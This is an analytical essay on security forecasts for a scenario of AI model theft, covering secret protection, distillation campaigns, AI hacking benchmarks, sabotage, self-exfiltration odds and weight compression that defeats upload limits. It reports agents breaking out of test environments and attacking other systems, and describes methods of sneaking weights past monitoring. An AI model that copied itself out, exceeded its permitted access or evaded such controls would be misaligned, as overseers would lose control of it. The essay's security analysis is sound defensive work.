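Dean's table has OpenBrain reaching SSL5 in December 2027, but his text says 2028, after another three to six months of work. The later date fits his other estimates better. If one compromised employee can leak 1 KB, a group of 100 has a 95% chance of containing none only if each person's chance of being compromised is below about 0.05%, a tenth of the rate Dean starts from. He therefore relies on relocating researchers and isolating their networks, which would make it hard for a spy to pass anything on.

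### RAND's study of algorithmic insights

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the most detailed public study of how to protect such secrets, which they call algorithmic insights. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty experts in security and AI research, ten of them attending in person, judged which methods each grade of attacker could use and how well the defences would work. The researchers converted the answers into scores and adjusted their requirements where the defences were too weak or too strong. They also searched the literature, interviewed participants and asked for comments on a draft.

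The study lists 44 methods of attack, most of them from RAND's earlier report on weights. Most of the six new ones involve listening, watching or talking, such as drawing information out of someone in conversation, approaching former employees, or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. In a more technical one, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model's later outputs reveal secrets.

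The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the 44 methods, such as finding exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems or tricking staff. These work mainly because the defender makes mistakes. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party without meaning any harm. Dean's count of compromised employees leaves such people out, since nobody has recruited or threatened them. So even if his figure of 20 for December 2026 is correct, more could leak than it suggests.

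Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs) on the pattern of RAND's levels for weights. Each one also includes the protections from the weight level with the same number:

| Level | Examples of added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on key devices | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
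| ISL3 | Formal compartments for different secrets; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks; shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel; duty to report relationships | Likely to change how the company operates |
| ISL5 | Work only at approved secure sites; no one in more than one top compartment; housing on site | Severe |

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that no one person or device holds all of them. The experts broadly agreed on this and on the two lowest levels. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding. Some of those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost, while those from intelligence mostly considered them essential for defending against states.

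Keeping information in compartments is also awkward for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company loses little by closing a fast internet connection, but it may lose part of the lead it is trying to protect if it stops its researchers from talking to each other. This is a stronger reason than carelessness to expect weak protection.

The study doesn't confirm Dean's numbers, because it gives no level for any real company. The researchers think most leading developers may already have many of the measures for the lower levels, which is loosely consistent with an SSL between 2 and 2.4. The study does cast doubt on the speed of Dean's forecast, in which OpenBrain rises from 2.4 to 5.0 in a year, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the facilities for ISL5 can take years to complete. Dean's timetable depends on AI systems that do most of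 the research and help monitor the staff.

### What a stolen secret is worth

A thief who steals only a method must still train a model with it, but can reuse the method for every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give more helpful answers. A company that had obtained this technique before it was published could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

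By their figures, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company six months behind in algorithms needs about 1.7 times as much computing power to get the same result. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, so as a rough estimate, learning all of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets would nearly make up for its shortage of chips.

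This estimate is close to an upper limit at the ordinary pace of research, because spies bring back fragments and some methods depend on hardware that DeepCent doesn't have. It also shows why export controls on chips and the protection of secrets depend on each other. A country that restricts a rival's chips gains less if the rival learns to use the chips it has more efficiently.

### How distillation works

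To distil a model, a company sends it many prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute with China is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, through accounts that hide who they are.

The copy learns what the answers reveal, such as how to break down a problem or when to test a piece of code. Answers that include the model's intermediate reasoning are especially useful, and The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that most distillers want this reasoning. Providers can hide it, but some distillers ask the model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

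Developers teach that reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is expensive because it requires a supply of suitable problems, a way to check the results, and enough computing power for all the failed attempts. A distiller can skip most of this by collecting successful attempts.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model suggests that such skills can transfer well. The company trained a smaller model on about 800,000 examples made with its larger ones, and the smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same smaller model, it solved 47%. The conditions favoured distillation, because DeepSeek owned the stronger model and could read all of its reasoning, and because answers to mathematics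 problems are easy to check. A research project that takes weeks is harder to reduce to examples, and a model trained only on successful attempts may be unable to recover when its own attempt goes wrong.

Distillation also doesn't reveal how the original company built its training problems or what it plans to try next. A distiller can copy only a model it can query. By February 2027 OpenBrain has sold access to Agent-1 but not to Agent-2, so distillation would bring DeepCent closer to the weaker model.

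### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a memo to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused mainly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He acknowledged that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

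Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. The company claimed that between 22 April and 5 June, people affiliated with Alibaba had collected over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. They targeted Claude's skill at software engineering and at long tasks with little supervision. The alleged campaign began the day before the White House memo and continued for six weeks after it.

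These figures help explain why such campaigns are hard to stop. They come to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A programmer who uses Claude for work could easily send more than that, so the provider has to notice that thousands of unremarkable accounts are part of the same campaign.

The American government gave its most detailed account on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, but did not claim that the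 government had ordered it.

Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners, then released Claude Fable to give the public some of the same abilities, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The agencies say in the advisory that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, one of the most advanced Chinese models. If that is right, restricting Mythos only delayed the distillation of some of its abilities.

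None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. The embassy had already called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's advances, especially its open models.

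The government has so far responded mostly with warnings and plans. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The September advisory recommends stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of accounts that run around the clock. It also suggests giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them or, as Help Net Security reports, sending their requests to a weaker model. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers, with no way of knowing. The agencies say Chinese companies already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the White House's plan would worry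 them much.

### How much distillation explains

The accusations are specific enough that large-scale distillation probably did take place, but it is much less clear how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from it. The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of exchanges shows how much effort a company put into collecting answers, not how much its model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the American data, which no outsider can do.

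The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after the first versions of R1 and V3 appeared. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but then the data can't explain the performance that made R1 famous in January 2025.

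The agencies are right that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out a lot, though DeepSeek had disclosed part of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the company said the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research. They add that analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. With that much equipment, distillation is not the only explanation for DeepSeek's success, and the RAND researchers attribute its results at least partly to better algorithms.

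American companies distil each other's models as well. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget. Since companies in both countries have used distillation, it is a weaker explanation for a gap between the countries, though this doesn't answer the accusations against the Chinese companies.

### How close a rival can stay without a theft

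Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download open-weight models, and many of them are Chinese.

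These estimates support the scenario's starting point, in which DeepCent is about six months behind before the theft. But they already include whatever Chinese companies gained from distillation and leaked secrets, so they don't show how far behind those companies would be without that help. They may also understate the gap. They compare released models, and American companies may have better ones in-house. They also rely on benchmarks, where a distilled model may do better than it would on unfamiliar work.

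Dean's supplement does not estimate how much DeepCent gains from distillation, which affects the value of the theft. In the earlier illustrative example, Agent-2 raised DeepCent's research multiplier from 1.5 to 3, adding nine months of ordinary research over six months. If distillation and leaked secrets had already raised the multiplier to 2 by then, the stolen weights would add only six months of research, a third less, and China would still run the same risk of American retaliation.

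DeepCent might get some of this benefit without training its own model. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its internal software. A Chinese company with access to an American model through a proxy can use it directly to speed up its own research, for as long as the provider doesn't notice.

The benefit shrinks when companies stop selling access to their best models. If an American company uses a new model internally for three months before selling access, and a Chinese company then needs six weeks to collect answers and two months to train on them, the copy arrives six and a half months after the original. That delay is tolerable at the ordinary pace of research. But if the original model triples the speed of research, its owner does about 20 months of ordinary algorithmic research in that time. If the American company never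 releases the model, its rival cannot distil it.

Secrets don't have this limitation, because a spy or a departing researcher can describe an unreleased model, as the last spy does with Agent-3 in AI 2027. But stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to create the model, and they allow far better distillation than a public service does. DeepCent could generate as many answers from Agent-2 as its chips allowed and see all the reasoning, without the risk of having its accounts closed.

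Theft is therefore most attractive to China when, as in the scenario, the leading company withholds a model that greatly speeds up research. If American companies keep selling their best models soon after building them, China can stay fairly close without risking a theft. But even perfect protection for the weights would not guarantee a lead, because a company at WSL5 and SSL2 could prevent the theft of Agent-2 and still lose the methods that a rival with enough chips would need to build something similar.

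## AI systems as attackers and defenders

RAND grades attackers by their staff, money and time. An AI system that did a hacking team's work for a few hundred dollars would make those grades less reliable, because a small group could then attack as effectively as a large one. Dean expects AI to take over more of the hacking on both sides during 2027, first breaking into networks and later sabotaging the other country's research.

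### How the forecast measures hacking skill

Dean starts with Cybench, a set of 40 problems from four professional hacking competitions. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest problem and 25 hours on the hardest. He forecasts what share of the problems each company's best internal model could solve, with up to ten attempts per problem and at no more than the cost of human labour. He projects future scores by fitting a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off near 100%.

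Dean then converts the score into a "hacking horizon". A model has a five-hour horizon if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top five-person team five hours. Competition problems are more clearly specified than real hacking tasks, so he treats solving all the competition problems of a given length as equivalent to solving half of the real tasks. He also divides the time by five, because organisers choose solvable problems, while a team attacking a real system may have to try about five approaches before one works. A model that solves all of Cybench, including the 25-hour problem, therefore has a five-hour horizon.

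Cybench can't measure anything beyond that point. For 2027, Dean assumes that hacking skill grows along with the AI R&D progress multiplier:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% | – | – | – |
| OpenBrain, hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
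| DeepCent, Cybench score | 35% | 50% | 90% | – | – | – |
| DeepCent, hacking horizon | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |

The later figures build on the five-hour figure, which is fragile. It depends on how long one team took with one problem, and a competition clock may keep running while the team sleeps or works on something else. Dividing by five is also questionable. If a real task takes five attempts of five hours each, the team spends 25 hours on it, but no attempt is harder than a five-hour competition problem. By that reasoning, a model that can solve 25-hour competition problems could handle real tasks that take people much longer, and Dean should have multiplied. Dividing makes more sense if the hard part of real hacking is recognising a dead end, which competitions test less.

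From December 2026 onwards, each doubling of OpenBrain's multiplier slightly more than triples its hacking horizon. Linking the two is partly justified because AI research and hacking both depend on skill with software. But the multiplier describes a whole company, including its computing power, so buying more chips can raise it without making the company's models better hackers. Hacking may also be easier to train, because the success of a break-in can be checked quickly, while a research idea may take weeks to test. The last figure in the series, 200,000 hours, cannot be checked because it represents about 100 years of full-time work for the team of five.

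To make the horizon easier to picture, Dean converts it into a number of top hackers. For August 2027, he multiplies 400 hours by five people to get 2,000 person-hours, then divides by an eight-hour day to get 250 hackers. This treats five people working for ten weeks as equal to 250 people working for one day. Few attacks can be divided up this way, because each step depends on what the attackers learned from the one before. Dean assumes that the advantages and drawbacks of large teams cancel out. He also defines these "top-hacker-equivalents" as the team a model could replace on 95% of tasks, but calculates them from a horizon at which the model fails half the time.

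Some of Dean's results for DeepCent don't follow his formula. Its 10-hour horizon in April 2027 should be equivalent to about six hackers working for a day, but his table lists 15, the same number as for OpenBrain, whose horizon is more than twice as long. Anyone comparing only the hacker counts would wrongly conclude that China had caught up two months after the theft.

### What models could do in 2026

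Dean forecast that an AI model would get a perfect score on Cybench in December 2026. Meserole, citing a document that Anthropic published in April 2026, told the House subcommittee that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every Cybench task. Anthropic may not have tested the model under Dean's conditions on cost and attempts. If it did, his conversion from Cybench scores to time horizons gives the model a five-hour horizon, eight months earlier than he forecast.

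Lifland and Kokotajlo graded other kinds of AI progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Hacking was ahead of the scenario while most other areas were behind it, which is another reason to doubt that research speed predicts hacking skill well.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests that are closer to a real attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

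Dean forecast a five-hour horizon for five people in December 2026, or 25 person-hours. By spring 2026, a model had completed a simulated 20-hour attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The forecast therefore looks about right, or somewhat too cautious, but the comparison uses only one simulated attack, and that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. The network also had no defenders, and AISI had given the model a way in.

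AISI's shorter tests support the forecast's pace up to the end of 2026. In February, the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The forecast has a similar rate, with OpenBrain's horizon doubling every 4.9 months to grow thirtyfold between December 2024 and December 2026. The two measures differ, however, because AISI requires 80% success and compares models with individual experts. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted.

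Dean's forecast for 2027 requires far faster growth, with OpenBrain's horizon doubling in under two months at the start of the year and about every two weeks at the end. Observers disagree about whether the acceleration has begun. Meserole argued in June that the latest models were in line with long-term trends and should not have surprised anyone. He relied mainly on a software engineering benchmark and on the number of previously unknown flaws that AI systems had found in real programs. In December, AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

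The institute had just published the results of a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with many recommended defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

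GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, $168 would pay for less than two hours of one expert's time, so the model probably met Dean's cost condition by a wide margin.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's important protections, and the systems lacked recent security updates. The network was small and, unlike most modern companies' networks, used no cloud services. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start. AISI's specialists made this mistake despite spending five months designing, building and securing the network with outside help. A laboratory's network is far larger and changes constantly, so it probably contains more such mistakes.

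The most important omission for weight theft is that nobody was watching for intruders. Zero Energy had automated protection on individual machines but no security team, whereas OpenBrain has both a security team and an AI monitor. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, suggests that this difference could matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success rate at evading detection was 52%, against 51%. A state that wants to spend months inside a laboratory's network before copying anything needs to be good at evading detection.

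Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating of the model as "Critical" for hacking, which AISI said its results support. OpenAI uses that rating for models that can, without human help, exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The disagreement may arise partly because Irregular seems to use the word "hardened" more strictly. Neither Irregular nor AISI tested a model against the servers that hold a leading laboratory's weights.

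### Who gains from cheap hacking

RAND's OC2 attacker, a professional hacker with up to $10,000, could pay for about 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. In 2024, before such models existed, RAND's experts judged which methods each grade of attacker could use. If a model gives a criminal gang the skill of a state-backed team, a laboratory with every SL3 measure in place may no longer stop 95% of OC3 attacks. The laboratory would then fall below WSL3 by Dean's definition unless it improved its defences.

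Most attackers can't yet use the best models this way. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a test that tries to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks seen in Britain are also less advanced than the tests. More AI-assisted attacks reached the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. But the attackers used known weaknesses and gained no new abilities from AI. The attacks had instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper, as the NCSC explained in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

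A thief who has the weights doesn't have to get past the provider's safeguards. He can run the model without anyone monitoring his requests, and train it to stop refusing them. AISI's results with safeguards off are therefore a reasonable guide to the hacking ability China would gain by stealing a model.

In Dean's forecast, Chinese AI contributes little to the theft itself. DeepCent's horizon is four to five hours at the midpoint between his figures for December 2026 and April 2027, while a top-priority state operation has around 1,000 people and several years. Many copies of a model could still do a lot of short tasks at once, and real Chinese models may be more capable than DeepCent's. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking at the time of its tests, was four to seven months behind the frontier. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If that gap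 holds, open models will match it between January and April 2027. The theft in the scenario falls in the middle of that period.

The gap is also close to Dean's. OpenBrain's curve reaches a two-hour horizon around the end of June 2026, and DeepCent reaches it in December, about six months later.

Defenders can use the same models. AISI spent two weeks using several of them to look for configuration errors in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed some real problems. A laboratory also has advantages over an attacker because it gets its own best model first, can let the model read all its code, and doesn't have to hide the search. But it has to fix what it finds before someone else exploits it, and the NCSC now advises organisations to do this within hours rather than days. Better software would also have given only limited protection against the theft of Agent-2, which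 began with an insider's credentials.

### The forecast of sabotage

After the theft, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries go on attacking each other's AI projects for the rest of 2027. Dean measures the effect as the percentage by which the attacks reduce the other side's progress multiplier. The last row below divides OpenBrain's hacking horizon by DeepCent's:

| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
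|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of DeepCent | Under 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of OpenBrain | Under 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OpenBrain's advantage in hacking horizon | 4 times | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 4 times | 50 times |

DeepCent's multiplier of 200 in December 2027 would thus have been about 333 without the American attacks. (Dean's own worked example has China slowing OpenBrain by 10% in August, but his table gives 3%. He seems to have used the figure for the other direction.)

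In Dean's account, the attackers try to stay hidden at first, because an undiscovered fault can hold back a project for weeks or months. Later they care less about being noticed. DeepCent's single isolated site is easier to defend than OpenBrain's scattered datacenters, but China still does less damage because its AI systems are much worse at hacking.

The forecast relies on the poll of about ten security specialists in January 2025. Dean asked them to suppose that China's AI could handle hacking tasks that take a top team one day. He then asked how much longer the American AI's tasks would have to be for sabotage to add a month to the American lead within three months, which means slowing China by about a third. They answered 23 days, which he interprets as a required advantage of 10 to 50 times. In his forecast, OpenBrain's advantage reaches 50 times in December, when DeepCent is slowed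 by 40%.

This applies the poll well outside the situation it described. The specialists considered a Chinese AI with a one-day horizon, but by December DeepCent's AI has a 4,000-hour horizon and can find and repair faults that a weaker AI would miss. A 50-fold advantage may help much less against such a defender. Dean tentatively expects both sides to be moving during 2028 towards a limit that favours defence. The poll question also didn't mention an isolated site. Isolation makes sabotage harder but doesn't rule it out. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection.

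Even if the December figure is right, most of the effect comes too late to help OpenBrain with the scenario's main decision. Interpolating between Dean's figures gives a slowdown of about 20% in mid-October, when a committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. At that rate, DeepCent would lose around six days of progress a month.

### Agents that left their test environments

Dean also estimates the chance of "self-exfiltration", in which an AI copies itself to storage outside where its overseers meant it to stay. He gives OpenBrain's best model a 1% chance in April 2027, 4% in August and 30% in December, and DeepCent's best model a 10% chance in December. The specialists he polled thought a model would need a hacking horizon of about 300 days to escape from an SL4 datacenter, and he lowered his estimates to allow for stronger security.

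No laboratory is known to have lost a model this way, but agents have already acted outside the limits their operators intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks to secure its research environments and expand monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). For work on its Astra model, it then required isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection of the weights.

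On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its own research systems. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unexpected and potentially harmful actions during a routine test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so this case is weaker evidence about containment than the break-in at Hugging Face.

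Neither incident was a theft of weights. An agent usually works on one machine while the model that directs it runs on another, so an agent can break out of its test environment without reaching the weights. But the incidents show that a laboratory can misjudge what its agents can reach, and such mistakes become more serious as agents take over the research. In the scenario, OpenBrain shuts out most of its staff in 2027 to guard against spies, but many of the Agent-3 copies that replace them need access to the same code and servers.

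## Security after the theft

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 but not its more valuable successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4. OpenBrain protects them mainly by slowing the connections that leave its datacenters.

### Closing the fast connections

After the theft, OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections between its datacenters and the outside world. Agent-3's weights take up about 10 TB, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that copying them by the method used to steal Agent-2 would now take more than three months, a rate of at most about 1.3 MB a second. The thieves copied Agent-2 at 25 GB a second, nearly 20,000 times as fast.

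Three months is long enough because DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain that summer. DeepCent would build a similar model itself before it finished copying Agent-3. The limit therefore only has to make copying take longer than the American lead lasts.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put OpenBrain at WSL4 after this change. That fits Dean's definition, since moving the weights out would now take more than two months. For SL4, though, RAND suggests letting out at most about 5% of the weights a year, and OpenBrain's limit is 80 times as high.

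OpenBrain was probably still at WSL2 when China attacked, although Dean puts it at WSL3. He considers restricting fast connections the main challenge of WSL3, and OpenBrain had left them open. Anthropic restricted its own outgoing traffic in May 2025 without waiting for a theft.

### Why China does not try again

Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the limit alone does not guarantee security against an OC5 operation, so OpenBrain also relies on advance warning. The government inspects the datacenters thoroughly and puts its spies on high alert, and American intelligence agencies are confident that they would notice China preparing such an attack.

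That confidence seems too high. The specialists Dean polled gave slightly less than even odds that the government would learn of a completed theft within a month, and preparations are usually harder to spot than a theft. In the scenario, a Chinese spy stays at OpenBrain until August and passes on the design of Agent-3, even though the agencies are supposed to be watching.

When writing the story, the scenario's authors thought a second theft was about as likely as not. They left it out partly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower to prepare. They also thought that China, only two or three months behind, would gain too little to justify the extra cost.

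The second reason is weaker than it looks, because two months of calendar time contain a great deal of research by then. Suppose DeepCent obtained OpenBrain's best model, could use it equally well, and would otherwise have built its own equivalent two months later. The table gives the extra research in months of work at ordinary speed. DeepCent's multiplier for June is an interpolation between Dean's figures for April and August:

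| | June 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's multiplier | 10 | 25 |
| DeepCent's multiplier | About 6 | 10 |
| Gain if the file arrives at once | 7 months | 30 months |
| Gain if copying takes 18 days | 5 months | 21 months |
| Gain if copying takes three months | None | None |

DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, so these gains are upper limits. By the same rough measure, the gain from stealing Agent-2 was at most nine months. A second theft in August could gain more than the first if the file could be copied out quickly, so China's decision depends mainly on how long the copying takes.

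### Shrinking the file

Someone who commented on AI 2027 before its release has since argued that China would probably steal OpenBrain's weights again. This reader had lost confidence in upload limits because developers were moving towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, and because it looked possible to compress models further than the scenario assumes. The reader still found it plausible that there would be only one theft.

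The table shows how long different files would take to leave at OpenBrain's limit of 1.3 MB a second. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that OpenBrain has a 2% chance each day of noticing the transfer:

| What the thief copies | Size | Time to copy | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3, complete | 10 TB | 90 days | 16% |
| Leading model of August 2027 | 8 TB | 72 days | 23% |
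| Leading model of December 2027 | 5 TB | 45 days | 40% |
| Agent-3, cut to a fifth | 2 TB | 18 days | 70% |
| Agent-3 at 1.15 bits per weight | 1.4 TB | 13 days | 77% |
| Agent-3 at 0.16 bits per weight | 0.2 TB | 2 days | 96% |

By December 2027 the limit would fail Dean's two-month test even without compression, because the leading model is smaller by then.

The last two rows come from research on compression for theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that developers normally compress a model so that it still runs efficiently. Thieves don't need the compressed file to run efficiently, so they can compress it much further and use computing power to repair the model once they have it.

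Their method splits the weights into small groups and, for each group, stores only the position of the closest match in a shared list. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After the transfer, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model a little more.

The researchers tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model that normally uses 16 bits per weight. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, it lost only 1.6% in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same repair, so the ability must have come from the compressed file.

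Brown and colleagues claim that thieves could compress models by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. Those factors are relative to a model stored at 16 bits per weight. Dean's file sizes assume eight bits per weight, so the equivalent range for Agent-3 is 8 to 50.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to Agent-3, which has several thousand times as many weights as Qwen2-1.5B. A somewhat larger model, Qwen2-7B, scored only 48.5% on the same exam at 1.52 bits per weight, though it had received much less repair. The researchers have some evidence that large models compress better, but they tested the largest one they discuss, Llama 3 70B, by measuring how closely its compressed weights matched the originals rather than how well it performed. Passing an exam is also much easier than doing weeks of independent research.

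The thief would have to compress the weights before sending them, which probably means running a large job on OpenBrain's own machines without anyone noticing. Repairing the compressed model afterwards would be less of an obstacle, since DeepCent has millions of chips and experience training models. Compressing the weights by a factor of five, enough to cut the copying time to 18 days, seems well within reach, so the objection is a strong one against the limit OpenBrain chooses.

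### How tight a limit can be

OpenBrain could respond by lowering the limit. Under RAND's cap of 5% a year, the 1.4 TB version of Agent-3 would take nearly three years to steal, and the 0.2 TB version about five months. Both times are longer than the American lead. Compression therefore defeats a loose limit much more easily than a tight one, and the practical problem is how far a company can reduce the data it sends out and still use its model.

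The idea of protecting weights by limiting uploads goes back at least to 2024. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* starts from the observation that weights are far larger than most files people want to protect. According to a reply in the comments, the method makes sense only if a company's normal output is roughly the same size as the weights.

That condition can hold even for a public service. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 5,000 words. At about six bytes a word, ten million users would receive 9 TB a month, close to the size of Agent-3's weights. With a hundred million users, or with images and video, the service would send out far more and need a higher limit.

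A thief could then hide pieces of the weights in the answers. In an example from the same comments, each user session leaks 128 bytes of a 0.64 TB model. The theft takes about 500 months at ten million sessions a month, but only five months at a billion. OpenBrain can prevent this more easily than a company with a public service, because it uses its best models internally.

According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic uses upload limits to get strong guarantees against theft. The company doesn't appear to have published its limit, so outsiders can't work out how long it would take to transfer a copy of Claude's weights out. Because Anthropic sells access to its models on a large scale, the limit has to be high enough to let its customers' answers through.

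Compression can also help defenders. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two Anthropic researchers, tested how far they could compress a model's answers. In one method, the model first rewrites its answer more briefly. A program then encodes the text using a language model's next-word predictions, so that predictable words take up very little space. This reduced answers to about 3% of their original size.

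If nearly all outgoing data is text, a company could use this to lower its limit by a factor of about 33 and still send the same answers. If OpenBrain lowered its limit that much, a thief would need 14 months to send out the 1.4 TB file and two months to send out the 0.2 TB file.

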